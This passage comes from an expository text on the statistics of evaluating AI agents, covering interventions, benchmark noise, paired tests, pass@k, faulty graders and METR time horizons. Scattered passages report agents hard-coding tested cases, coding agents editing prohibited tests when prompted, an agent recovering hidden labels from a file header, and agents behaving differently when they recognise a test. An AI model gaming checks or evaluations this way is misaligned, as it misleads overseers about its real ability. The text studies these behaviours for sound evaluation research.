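The values of 0.996 probably represent perfect records. The researchers used a flat prior, so n successes in n runs give an estimate of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 0.996 for n = 250.

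### Observing a cue and setting it

The first two rows of the table differ because conditioning and intervening are different operations. To condition on a left-hand pill, the evaluator selects the runs in which the pill happened to be on the left. To intervene, she puts it there whatever the floor is, which statisticians write as do(R = left). Both operations average the agent's behaviour over the two floors, but with different weights:

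$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid R{=}\text{left}) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\,P(F{=}f \mid R{=}\text{left})$$

$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid \mathrm{do}(R{=}\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\,P(F{=}f)$$

A floor-follower turns left with probability 1 on the left-hand floor and 0 on the other. If the pill happened to be on the left, the floor is certain to be the left-hand one, so the first sum is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If the evaluator put the pill there, the floor is the left-hand one half the time, so the second sum is 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

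The second formula depends on what the agent does when floor and pill disagree. In ordinary mazes they always agree, so someone has to build mismatched ones. But real cues are rarely perfect. If the floor matched the pill only 90% of the time, 20 ordinary runs would include two mismatches on average, with only a 12% chance of none. An evaluator should search her existing logs for mismatches before she builds anything, because each one is very informative. If each agent follows its own rule with probability 0.996, a single run in a mismatched maze favours the correct model by 249 to 1.

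Moving the pill can show that the agent doesn't follow it, but not what the agent follows instead. Déletang and colleagues knew to test the floor because they had built the correlation themselves. They acknowledge that identifying the responsible cue can be much harder than discovering that one exists.

### Tags and sales lines

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, ran the equivalent of the maze experiment on a language model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 maths questions, for which a Python interpreter helps. In one version of the training, a meaningless tag that looked like a web-index reference came before every factual question and no maths question. They then gave the model new maths questions both with and without the tag.

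On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of questions with the tag and 0.9% without it. When the training had included no tags, it searched on 1.5% with the tag and 0.1% without. The tag barely affected accuracy, which was 83.0% with it and 84.4% without, so an evaluator who graded only the answers would have missed the difference in searching.

Tags that looked like Python code, placed before the maths questions in training, hardly increased the use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model had not learned the maths task. Its accuracy on maths stayed at 45–50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. They suggest that an agent forms such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well, but one learned task and one unlearned task are weak evidence for this.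 Learning the task was clearly not enough to produce a strong shortcut, because code-like tags on the factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

An evaluator can change a cue in the environment without retraining the agent. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) altered web pages before showing them to shopping agents that had to choose between two products. They placed a line such as "This product is a best seller!" under the first product, the second or neither. Ten such lines, 50 pairs of products and three conditions gave 1,500 configurations, and they ran over 80,000 trials in all with 17 AI models. Differences in order, rating, price and sales lines shifted the agents' choices, in some cases by 90 percentage points or more. The average shifts for 30 people choosing between the same products were between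 4 and 10 points. Choosing the higher-rated product was reasonable, because the agents had no information about what the user wanted, but a choice that depends on which product the agent saw first is harder to defend.

### What would the same agent have done?

Sometimes the evaluator can't run the agent again, for example because she has only a single recording of someone else's agent, but she still wants to know what it would have done in other circumstances. Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with two identical rooms, each with a red pill and a green pill. One of two gates opens at random, and the episode ends when the agent takes a pill. Suppose the left gate opens and the agent takes the red pill. The evaluator wants to know whether it would have taken the red pill if the right gate had opened.

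In their causal model, the colour an agent takes depends on its type (red-loving or green-loving) and possibly on the gate, and nothing links the type to the gate. They gave each type a prior probability of one half. To estimate how often each type takes each colour, they trained one agent of each type and ran each many times.

Because the gate opens at random, observing that the right gate is open and opening it deliberately lead to the same prediction: an agent of unknown type takes red with probability 0.5. The recording changes the prediction because it is evidence about this particular agent. After one red choice, the probability that the agent is a red-lover rises from 0.5 to 0.996. If a red-lover takes red with probability 0.996 and a green-lover with probability 0.004, the probability that the same agent would have taken red in the other room is

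$$0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 = 0.992$$

This matches the value in the paper.

The answer depends on the assumption that there are only two types of agent. A third type might take red in the left room and green in the right, and the recording would fit it as well as it fits a red-lover. If all three types are equally common, the probability of red in the other room falls from 0.992 to 0.50. If only one agent in a hundred is of the third type and the rest divide equally, the probability is 0.97. The recording is the same in every case, so the difference comes entirely from what the evaluator knows about the population the agent came from. Déletang and colleagues conclude that a meaningful answer is impossible without a suitable reference population. Even with one, nobody can check the answer directly, because that would mean going back and opening the other gate.

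### Every run fits two agents

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) define a score as failing to identify a property of an agent if two policies can have the same score but differ in that property. In one of their examples, two agents try to fix a bug. One hard-codes the cases that the unit tests check, and the other repairs the algorithm. Both pass the tests, but anyone who reads their edits can tell them apart.

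Reading the whole record of a run is not always enough to tell two agents apart. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves this for agents that answer scientific questions by analysing a dataset. For any sequence of steps and final answer that an agent produces on a dataset, Zhang and Li construct two agents that would both produce exactly that record. When someone edits the data to support a different answer, one agent switches to the new answer and the other keeps the old one. An evaluator who has only the original run has the same information about both agents, so she must give them the same score.

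The proof assumes that any policy is possible and that the evaluator has only the answer key and the run on the original data. It shows only that both agents could exist, so an evaluator who knows how similar agents usually behave can still judge which is more probable, as in the gated room.

The same construction works after an intervention too. Two agents can agree on the original data and on one edited version but disagree on the next, so each edit rules out some policies and never leaves just one. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this reasoning to hypotheses about an AI model's alignment, which no evaluation can separate if they give the same probabilities to everything it records. (An agent that acts differently because it recognises a test is an especially awkward case, since an edited test is still a test.)

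Zhang and Li also checked how often real agents fail to follow the data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and made three kinds of edited dataset for each. One kept the evidence intact but shuffled the cells and renamed identifiers, one removed the evidence for the correct answer, and one made the data support a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that every edit had its intended effect. They also rewrote every file in a standard way, because during development an agent had recovered the original labels from a filename hidden in a file header.

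Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data supported a different answer, they switched to it in 61% of runs. In 41% of runs, the agent met all three of Zhang and Li's conditions: its answer was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and switched when the evidence supported a different answer. Shuffling and renaming changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

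The agents' failure to switch doesn't seem to be fully explained by the distrust a competent biologist might have for data that contradict well-known biology. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and the agents switched in only 67% of runs even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary. The multiple-choice format is a better explanation. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset but chose it as "the only option left", which is sound reasoning if it has to choose something. When the researchers added an option that the data were insufficient, the credit agents earned for such answers fell by more than half.

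For ten questions, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when they saw the real names. This is the best evidence that the agents could already analyse the data but that their prior knowledge was competing with it.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

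If an evaluator can make stronger assumptions about the agent, she can rule out some behaviour without testing it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much. They assume that:

- the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever had the highest expected utility in that model
- its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, which they call grounding
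- the evaluator can observe the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows the exact probabilities of all the observed variables under each decision, which requires the agent to have tried every decision
- both the agent and the evaluator know which variable will change, and to what value.

The paper's example is a medical AI system that chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. In training, 40% of patients are at level 1, where A helps half of them and B helps all. The other 60% are at level 0, where each treatment helps a third. Suppose a new drug puts every patient at level 1. Which treatment will the system choose?

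There are no data on how the 60% of patients who were at level 0 would respond at level 1, so B may not be the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one. One causal model fits the training data perfectly and predicts that B would help 80% of all patients and A only 20%, so a system with this model would choose B. Another fits equally well but predicts 40% for B and 80% for A, so a system with that model would choose A.

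The patients already at level 1 give B a lead of 0.2 in the proportion of all patients helped. The rest could add or subtract up to 0.6, so B's lead could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. In general, if the agent knows nothing else about the case, the smallest possible lead of decision d over decision d* under a new condition z is

$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0) - 1$$

Here Y = 1 means success, and the subscript shows which decision the agent takes in training. The evaluator can rule out d* only if this bound is positive for some alternative d. Bellot and colleagues prove that otherwise there are always two models that fit the training data but lead to opposite choices. If the decisions don't affect how often the new condition z occurs, the bound can't exceed 2P(z) − 1, so the evaluator can't rule out any decision unless z already held in more than half of the training cases.

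Training in several environments narrows the range. If the agent learns that a variable will behave differently but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The range also widens if the assumptions hold only approximately. In the example, if the system's model may differ from the true training probabilities by up to 0.1, B's smallest possible lead falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system instead pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates success, the smallest possible lead is −0.64. These limits apply even with unlimited data, so an evaluator with a few hundred trials can rule out even less.

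### Interventions in the middle of a run

All the changes so far came before the run started, but some differences appear only if the evaluator intervenes during it. In another of Déletang and colleagues' mazes, a tile at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor, and the agent can see only the tiles around it. Two agents turned the right way at least 97% of the time. One had an internal memory, while the other had none and apparently stored the information in its position by walking along one wall or the other. The researchers pushed each agent across to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with a memory still turned correctly with probability 0.996, but the memoryless agent's success rate fell to 0.107 after one type of tile and 0.004 after the other.

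*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with language-model agents without rewinding them. In one experiment, a customer-service agent proposed tool calls, such as looking up an order or cancelling it. The equivalent of a coin toss decided whether each call went straight through or a stronger AI model reviewed it first. The randomisation is necessary because in normal use people tend to review the calls that look doubtful, so reviewed calls could go wrong more often than others even if the reviews helped.

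A single run contains many of these coin tosses, so the researchers could use the same set of runs to estimate the effect of a review at many different points. For a given kind of call, they compared the final outcomes when the call was reviewed and when it was not. To reduce noise, they used the history of each run to predict its outcome. Because the probability of a review was exactly one half, poor predictions would make the estimate less precise but not bias it. The result is the effect of one review when later reviews remain random. To estimate the effect of a rule such as reviewing every cancellation and nothing else, they needed further assumptions about how the effects depend on the history. They checked their estimates for nine such rules against 456 new runs each, and for every rule the 95% interval from the random reviews overlapped with the one from the new runs.

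The average for a broad group of calls could hide a smaller group that is useful to review. In simulated phone tasks, reviewing calls involving time and calculations raised the agent's score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the single tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). However, this tool was one of 49 overlapping groups, and the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect anywhere, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero.

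A third experiment tested an intervention meant to do harm. A coding agent had up to six attempts at each problem, and some problems had contradictory tests. After each of the first five failures, the agent received at random either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The table shows how much the message increased the probability of a detected violation.

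| When the message arrived | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| With fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| With at least 80% of the tests passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Sawarni and colleagues infer that the agent is easier to lead astray when it is running out of attempts or has nearly finished. The evidence is stronger for the second claim. If we treat the estimates as independent, the last two rows differ by about 2.7 standard errors and the first two by about 1.7. The agents in all three experiments ran on relatively small AI models, and the researchers leave open whether more capable models would be less susceptible or susceptible in different ways.

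## Coding agents run again and again on the same tasks

An agent can get different scores on two runs in the same environment. Developers usually run a coding agent once on each task in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a grader) and publish the percentage it solved. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent through the whole benchmark ten times to measure how much that percentage varies.

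The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its changes work. The researchers put three AI models into two harnesses each, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They ran every combination repeatedly at two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of one), for a total of 120 runs through the benchmark and 60,000 trials. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

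| AI model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time and at least 3 points about a sixth of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of 2 to 3 points may be only noise. If a developer ran an unchanged agent ten times and published only the best run, the published score would be, on average, about 2.3 points above the agent's mean.

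At temperature 0 a model should always pick the most probable token, so all ten runs should be identical. In practice, rounding errors depend on how the server divides up the work, and they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. The spread at temperature 0 was no smaller for any of the six agents and larger for four of them, though the increase may be noise (pooled over the six agents, its p-value is about 0.16). Setting the temperature to 0 therefore didn't make the runs reproducible, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

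Small differences between runs grow because everything a model writes becomes part of its next input. In two runs of Qwen3-32B on one task at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run went straight to a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

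These models are weak by current standards, but stronger ones vary too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark built on 32 web applications, includes three runs each for several commercial models. The standard deviation of the score was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Tiers of models differ by 0.05 or more on this score. The results are weak evidence that Fable 5 is steadier, because with three runs each, a sixfold ratio between two standard deviations only just reaches the 5% significance level. This ratio also compares the extremes of a larger group, which makes a large ratio more likely to arise by chance.

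### Four explanations for a three-point gain

Suppose a developer announces a new version of a coding agent, which scores 58% where the old one scored 55%. At least four models of the result are worth considering:

- the two versions are equally good, and the new one had a luckier run
- the new version has a better AI model
- the AI model is no better, but the harness is
- the new version ran on a different sample of tasks, which happened to be easier.

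The score does little to separate a real gain from luck. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, a three-point lead between two single runs is only 2.7 times as probable if the true gain is three points as it is if the true gain is zero. An evaluator who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still give luck a probability of about 27%.

Repeated runs on the same tasks can't separate the effect of a better AI model from that of a better harness, and the harness can change scores a lot. In the table, switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature raises Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points and lowers Devstral-2's by 28.6. Because the same switch helps one model and hurts the other, no fixed correction for the harness could make the models' scores comparable.

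*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in the public SWE-bench leaderboards. Entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine different harnesses solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries span 8.8 points. Different teams submitted these entries at different times, so the harness may not account for all of the range. Three entries with the same model and a harness of the same name solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

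### Giving each task its own success probability

To deal with the fourth explanation, the evaluator can let the success probability ρ vary from task to task. Milletarì and Kundu treat the benchmark's tasks as random draws from a larger population. The agent's score then varies for two reasons: the same task can turn out differently on another run, and another set of tasks could be harder or easier. If M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs and τ² the variance of ρ between tasks, the variance of the average score is

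$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 40% of 500 tasks, never succeeds on 30%, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 30%. Its expected score is 40 + 15 = 55%. Only the 150 uncertain tasks can change the score from one run to the next. The result on each has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ) = ½ × ½ = 0.25, where ρ is the agent's probability of success on the task. The average variance over all 500 tasks is therefore 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the standard deviation of the score between runs is √(0.075/500), or 1.2 percentage points.

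If someone also redraws the tasks, each result is a success with probability 0.55. The variance per task is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and the standard deviation rises to 2.2 points. The difference between the two variances, 0.1725, is τ².

| Question | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| How close is the score to the agent's long-run average on these 500 tasks? | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
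| How close is it to the agent's success rate on all tasks of this kind? | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

A developer who wants to know whether a score will hold up if someone repeats the test needs the first row. A customer who wants to know how the agent will do on her own bugs needs the second. The nine extra runs barely help her, because they make the results on these tasks more precise but add no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

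An easy mistake is to treat all 5,000 results as independent, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs, the same mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct one was 7.3.

Even the second row relies on the assumption that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories, which probably don't include the customer's.

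### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so the difference between the scores varies less than it would on separate sets of tasks. Suppose two copies of the agent in the example each run once. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.1 points if they get separate samples of 500 tasks, and 1.7 points if they get the same 500.

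When two agents run on the same tasks, a paired test can compare them task by task. McNemar's test, the usual one for passes and failures, uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to favour one as the other, so the p-value comes from the binomial distribution for tosses of a fair coin.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to each pair of neighbours in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. The smallest p-value was 0.545. Neighbours typically disagreed on 61 tasks, and their totals differed by one. With 61 disagreements, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if the split is at least 39 to 22, a lead of 3.4 percentage points. Without pairing, the lead would have to be over 5 points. The leaderboard still distinguishes some agents, since 194 of all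 435 pairs in the top thirty differed at the 5% level, though only 41 did after a correction for the number of comparisons. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and agents of very different abilities, 14 of 23 pairs of neighbours differed significantly.

The top agents tie so often partly because they solve mostly the same tasks. All of the top ten solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, and none solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguish them.

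Running each agent several times makes a paired test more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures by how much. It separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, and averaging over repeated runs can remove it.

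In one example, he used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same version of an AI model. A paired comparison with one attempt per task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.09). Averaging each task over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised this to 3.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.0005). Data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise, because such closely related models tend to fail the same tasks.

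This affects how to use the sample sizes that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. To detect a true difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% level, when the standard deviation between runs is σ, each agent needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, this means 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. The formula leaves out data noise, so it only applies to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. For two versions of one agent, the omission may matter little. For two unrelated agents, 36 runs could establish a one-point lead that disappears on other tasks.

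### What intraclass correlation measures

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}$$

This ratio, which is 0.1725/0.2475 or 0.70 in the example, is also the correlation between the results of two runs on the same randomly chosen task. The higher it is, the less a repeated attempt adds to what the first one showed about the population of tasks. At 0.70, the 5,000 results from ten runs provide about as much information as 690 independent results.

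An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore try more tasks before repeating any. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 attempts, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks.

They also measured the intraclass correlation for agents that answer questions using tools, usually with 64 attempts per question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. They recommend reporting it as a measure of consistency, and argue that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises too.

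Mustahsan and colleagues' own figures show that this advice is wrong. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an intraclass correlation of 0.304, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an intraclass correlation of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent. But their figures imply that the variance within questions was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on the same question varied more. GPT-5's intraclass correlation was higher because it could answer some of the questions reliably, which increased the differences between questions. GPT-4o's results varied little because it nearly always failed.

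An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task is reliable in the ordinary sense, but its intraclass correlation is zero. Low variance alone is also a poor sign of quality. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve code without changing what it does, one agent scored exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

The estimates can also be unreliable when there are few attempts. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64. Most of this drop probably comes from the estimation formula, which counts the noise in each question's average as a difference between questions.

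### At least once, or every time

Two measures show how an agent's successes are distributed over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability ρ, they are 1 − (1 − ρ)<sup>k</sup> and ρ<sup>k</sup>. If an agent has succeeded c times in m attempts at a task, the unbiased estimates are

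$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

These are the proportions of all possible sets of k attempts, out of the m observed, that contain at least one success or only successes. The evaluator calculates them for each task and then averages over tasks. She can't start from the average score, as a comparison of two agents shows:

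| | Score | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the example | 55% | 69% | 41% |
| Agent that succeeds 55% of the time on every task | 55% | 98% | 5% |

Which agent is better depends on how people will use it. Pass@5 matters to someone who can easily check five attempts and keep one that works. A company that lets an agent change customers' bookings unsupervised should care about pass^5.

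Real agents look much more like the first row. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym scored 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Dividing tasks into those an agent solves always, never or half the time fits these results surprisingly well. For DeepSWE-preview, the score and pass^5 imply that it always solves 14% of tasks, never solves 45% and solves 40% half the time. The model then predicts a pass@5 of 53.3% and a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 points, compared with the observed 52.9% and 1.5. For Devstral-2 it predicts 77.9% and 1.2 points, compared with 76.2% and 1.1. The true probabilities surely vary more, but three groups explain most of the spread.

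The measures can also show what training changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks, such as customer support for a bank. Its average score rose by 4 to 15 points in each of five areas, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. Milletarì and Kundu suggest that training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

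Estimates for a single task are much less precise than these averages. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested whether agents do worse when someone rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, with 20 runs per condition. Even if an agent solves a task in all 40 runs, the 95% interval for the difference between conditions is ±16 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the interval excluded zero in only 7 of 224 combinations of task and agent, fewer than the 11 expected by chance at the nominal 5% rate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs of each setup on one task, which gives much more precise estimates for that task but no information about others.

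### How many tasks a decision needs

Running an agent on every task is expensive, so evaluators would like to run only a fraction of them. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, took finished results for pairs of agents, revealed them in random orders, and checked how soon a partial run would support the same verdict as the full benchmark. He counted a fraction as sufficient if the rate of wrong verdicts was at most 5%, at most a quarter of comparisons ended without a verdict, and the fraction included a share of every group of tasks, such as those from one repository.

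Running 15% of the tasks was enough to decide which agent scored higher on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and 25% was enough on tau-bench, where they deal with customers. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and even 95% was not enough on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks. Partial runs on SWE-bench mostly ended without a verdict and rarely gave a wrong one. With a quarter of the Verified tasks, 94% of comparisons remained unresolved.

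The fraction of tasks required depends on how large a difference the evaluator cares about. If she only needs to know whether one agent leads by more than 10 points, 35% of the Lite tasks are enough.

Huang's standard of correctness is the verdict of the full benchmark, so an agent that leads by a single task counts as the better one. The results between neighbours on the leaderboard suggest that many such verdicts would change if someone ran the agents again. A partial run that leaves a close comparison unresolved may therefore be more accurate than the full run it fails to match. (An evaluator who checks the results as they come in and stops when they look convincing also needs a stopping rule that allows for the repeated checks.)

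### When the grader is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that tasks are correctly marked as solved or unsolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

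In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In 26 more, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

Suppose an agent writes a correct solution 90% of the time on every task, but the grader always rejects its work on the 82 flawed tasks. The table shows how these rejections change the results.

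| | Sound grader | 82 tasks impossible to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 90% | 75% |
| Highest possible score | 100% | 83.6% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.60 |

The agent is the same in both columns. More runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the grader makes the same mistakes every time, and the standard deviation hardly changes. On the scale that Mustahsan and colleagues use, the faulty grader even raises the benchmark's reliability rating from "poor" to "moderate".

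Some of the tasks that agents never solve really are too hard. Before these agents existed, annotators estimated how long each task would take a person. Liu and colleagues report that 33% of the tasks that none of the top ten agents solved were estimated to take over an hour, and that the tasks all ten solved were generally easier. But these estimates can't show whether the tests are sound, so someone has to read the tests.

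An agent can sometimes solve a flawed task because it has seen the answer. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that AI developers also use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, more than enough for an agent that remembers answers to outscore one that programs better. A paired test would treat this lead as real, which it is on these tasks.

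The audit can't be used to estimate the proportion of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. Those tasks are the right place to look for tests that reject correct solutions, but tests that accept incorrect ones would be more common among the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, which the engineers did not review.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the advice. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and judged this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models had already scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at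 least 10% of all tasks.

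## METR's time horizon: one set of runs, several estimates

A score of 80% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the benchmark's tasks are. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, therefore converts an agent's results into a length of time. The 50% time horizon, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it, is the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI model completes half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled programmer 12 hours. (The agent usually needs much less time than that, so the horizon isn't how long it can work unsupervised.)

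When METR introduced the measure, the horizon of the best AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People have since cited METR's chart of this growth to argue both for investing in AI and for slowing it down. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that a horizon is a statistical estimate, not a physical measurement. The same runs can give very different horizons under different assumptions.

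### From pass rates to hours

METR first times skilled professionals on its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR has no usable times for 29% of the 228 tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those. The agent then attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

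METR fits a logistic curve to these results. If p is the agent's probability of success on a task of length t, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so at the 80% horizon (t/h)<sup>β</sup> must equal ¼:

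$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows what this gives for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Slope β | 80% horizon | Success on 1-minute tasks | Success on 30-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 minutes | 96.4% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 71 minutes | 98.1% | 37% |
| 1 | 3 hours | 99.9% | 29% |
| 2 | 6 hours | over 99.99% | 14% |

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a slope of about 0.6.

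The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks and nothing else changes, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall. METR (2026) acknowledges this in a note on the measure's limitations and describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

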